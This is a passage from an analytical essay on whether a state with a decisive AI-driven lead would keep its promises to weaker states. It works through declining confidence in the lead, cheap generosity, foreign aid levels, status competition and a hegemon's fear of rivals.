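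While the gap stays small, weaker states can also turn to the rival power. A country that the United States had cheated might buy AI services from China, or vice versa, which corresponds to the escape to a rival in Thompson's second model. This competition would disappear if either the United States or China pulled far enough ahead.

Rivals unsure how long a lead will last may hold off on a preventive war, but whether the leader keeps its promises depends on how long the leader itself expects the lead to last.

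Suppose the leader needs nothing from the others now, but having kept its promises will be worth 400 to it if its lead ends, as in the earlier example of a declining hegemon. With d = 0.9, it will accept restraint that lowers its payoff by up to 360 times the chance that the lead ends before next year. Suppose also that it thinks its lead is equally likely to be permanent or to have a 10% chance of ending each year.

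| Years the lead has already lasted | Leader's estimate of the chance that it ends before next year | Largest yearly cost of restraint accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 18 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 9.3 |
| 20 | 1.1% | 3.9 |

The leader's strength is the same in every row. Each year that nobody catches up gives it more reason to think nobody ever will, so its promises weaken even if it was honestly unsure at the start. Weaker states that rely on its doubts should therefore ask early for most of what they want.

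### Generosity that costs almost nothing

A hegemon might share even if other countries had no leverage over it, because sharing would hardly affect its own standard of living. If AI made its economy a hundred times as large as today's world economy, 1% of its income would equal everything the world produces now. Its leaders and voters would need to care only slightly about foreigners to give that much. Citizens do send money to disaster victims they will never meet, though an AI indifferent to people might have no such concern.

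In Yudkowsky's analogy, Arnault could send a stranger $77 without noticing but would say no. Rich people do give money away, however. In 2019 Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. They chose the cause themselves, and the gift brought them public credit. A dominant power might give in the same way, to countries and projects it liked and on terms it could change.

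Foreign aid is the nearest evidence of how much rich states give to others. Donor governments gave about 0.5% of their national income in the early 1960s and about 0.33% in 2024, although they had become several times richer. If a hegemon with the economy imagined above gave 0.33%, other countries would still receive a third of today's world output. But governments also give aid to win allies, votes and contracts, and a hegemon that needed none of these would have less reason to give. Although American aid was only about 0.2% of national income in 2024, the Trump administration cancelled most of the programmes in 2025 and closed the agency that ran them.

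A hegemon that competes for status loses more by being generous. Suppose the hegemon has an income of 10,000 and the others have 10 between them, so it is a thousand times richer. If it gives them 100, its own income falls by 1%, but it is now only ninety times richer. A government that cares about how far ahead it is may see this as a large loss. Hume observed that one person's "frivolous vanity" often costs more than bread for many families and even provinces. A hegemon worried about its position would probably prefer to give medicines or food, which would leave the others dependent, and withhold chips and weapons, which might let them catch up.

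A dominant state's desire for status can also give weaker states leverage. Patell and Guest think that a state with a decisive advantage might still see a loss in ruling as a tyrant when it could have been admired as a "beacon of prosperity". Admiration is worth more when it comes from people who are free to withhold it, so weaker states would still have something to offer. Patell and Guest doubt that this alone would make a promise credible.

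Changes of leadership do less to undermine a promise of payments than a promise not to attack. If one government in four stopped the payments, recipients would still be paid about three-quarters of the time. But every government has to keep a promise not to attack. If each had a one-in-twenty chance of breaking it, the chance that ten in a row would keep it would be about 60%. Slight goodwill might therefore give recipients a fairly steady income but not security.

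Mild scruples might restrain a government that values extra wealth less as it grows richer, as in Forethought's example of two powers dividing 10,000 units. But a government with an open-ended aim, such as settling as much of space as possible, might want every additional unit. Power could also change the people who hold it, and no official has experienced anything like a decisive advantage.

A hegemon's fear may be harder to overcome than its greed. A very rich hegemon would gain little by seizing its neighbours' farms and factories, but it might still worry that one of them would build a rival AI or a new weapon. The richer it was, the more it could lose, and the more willing it would be to spend on preventing this.
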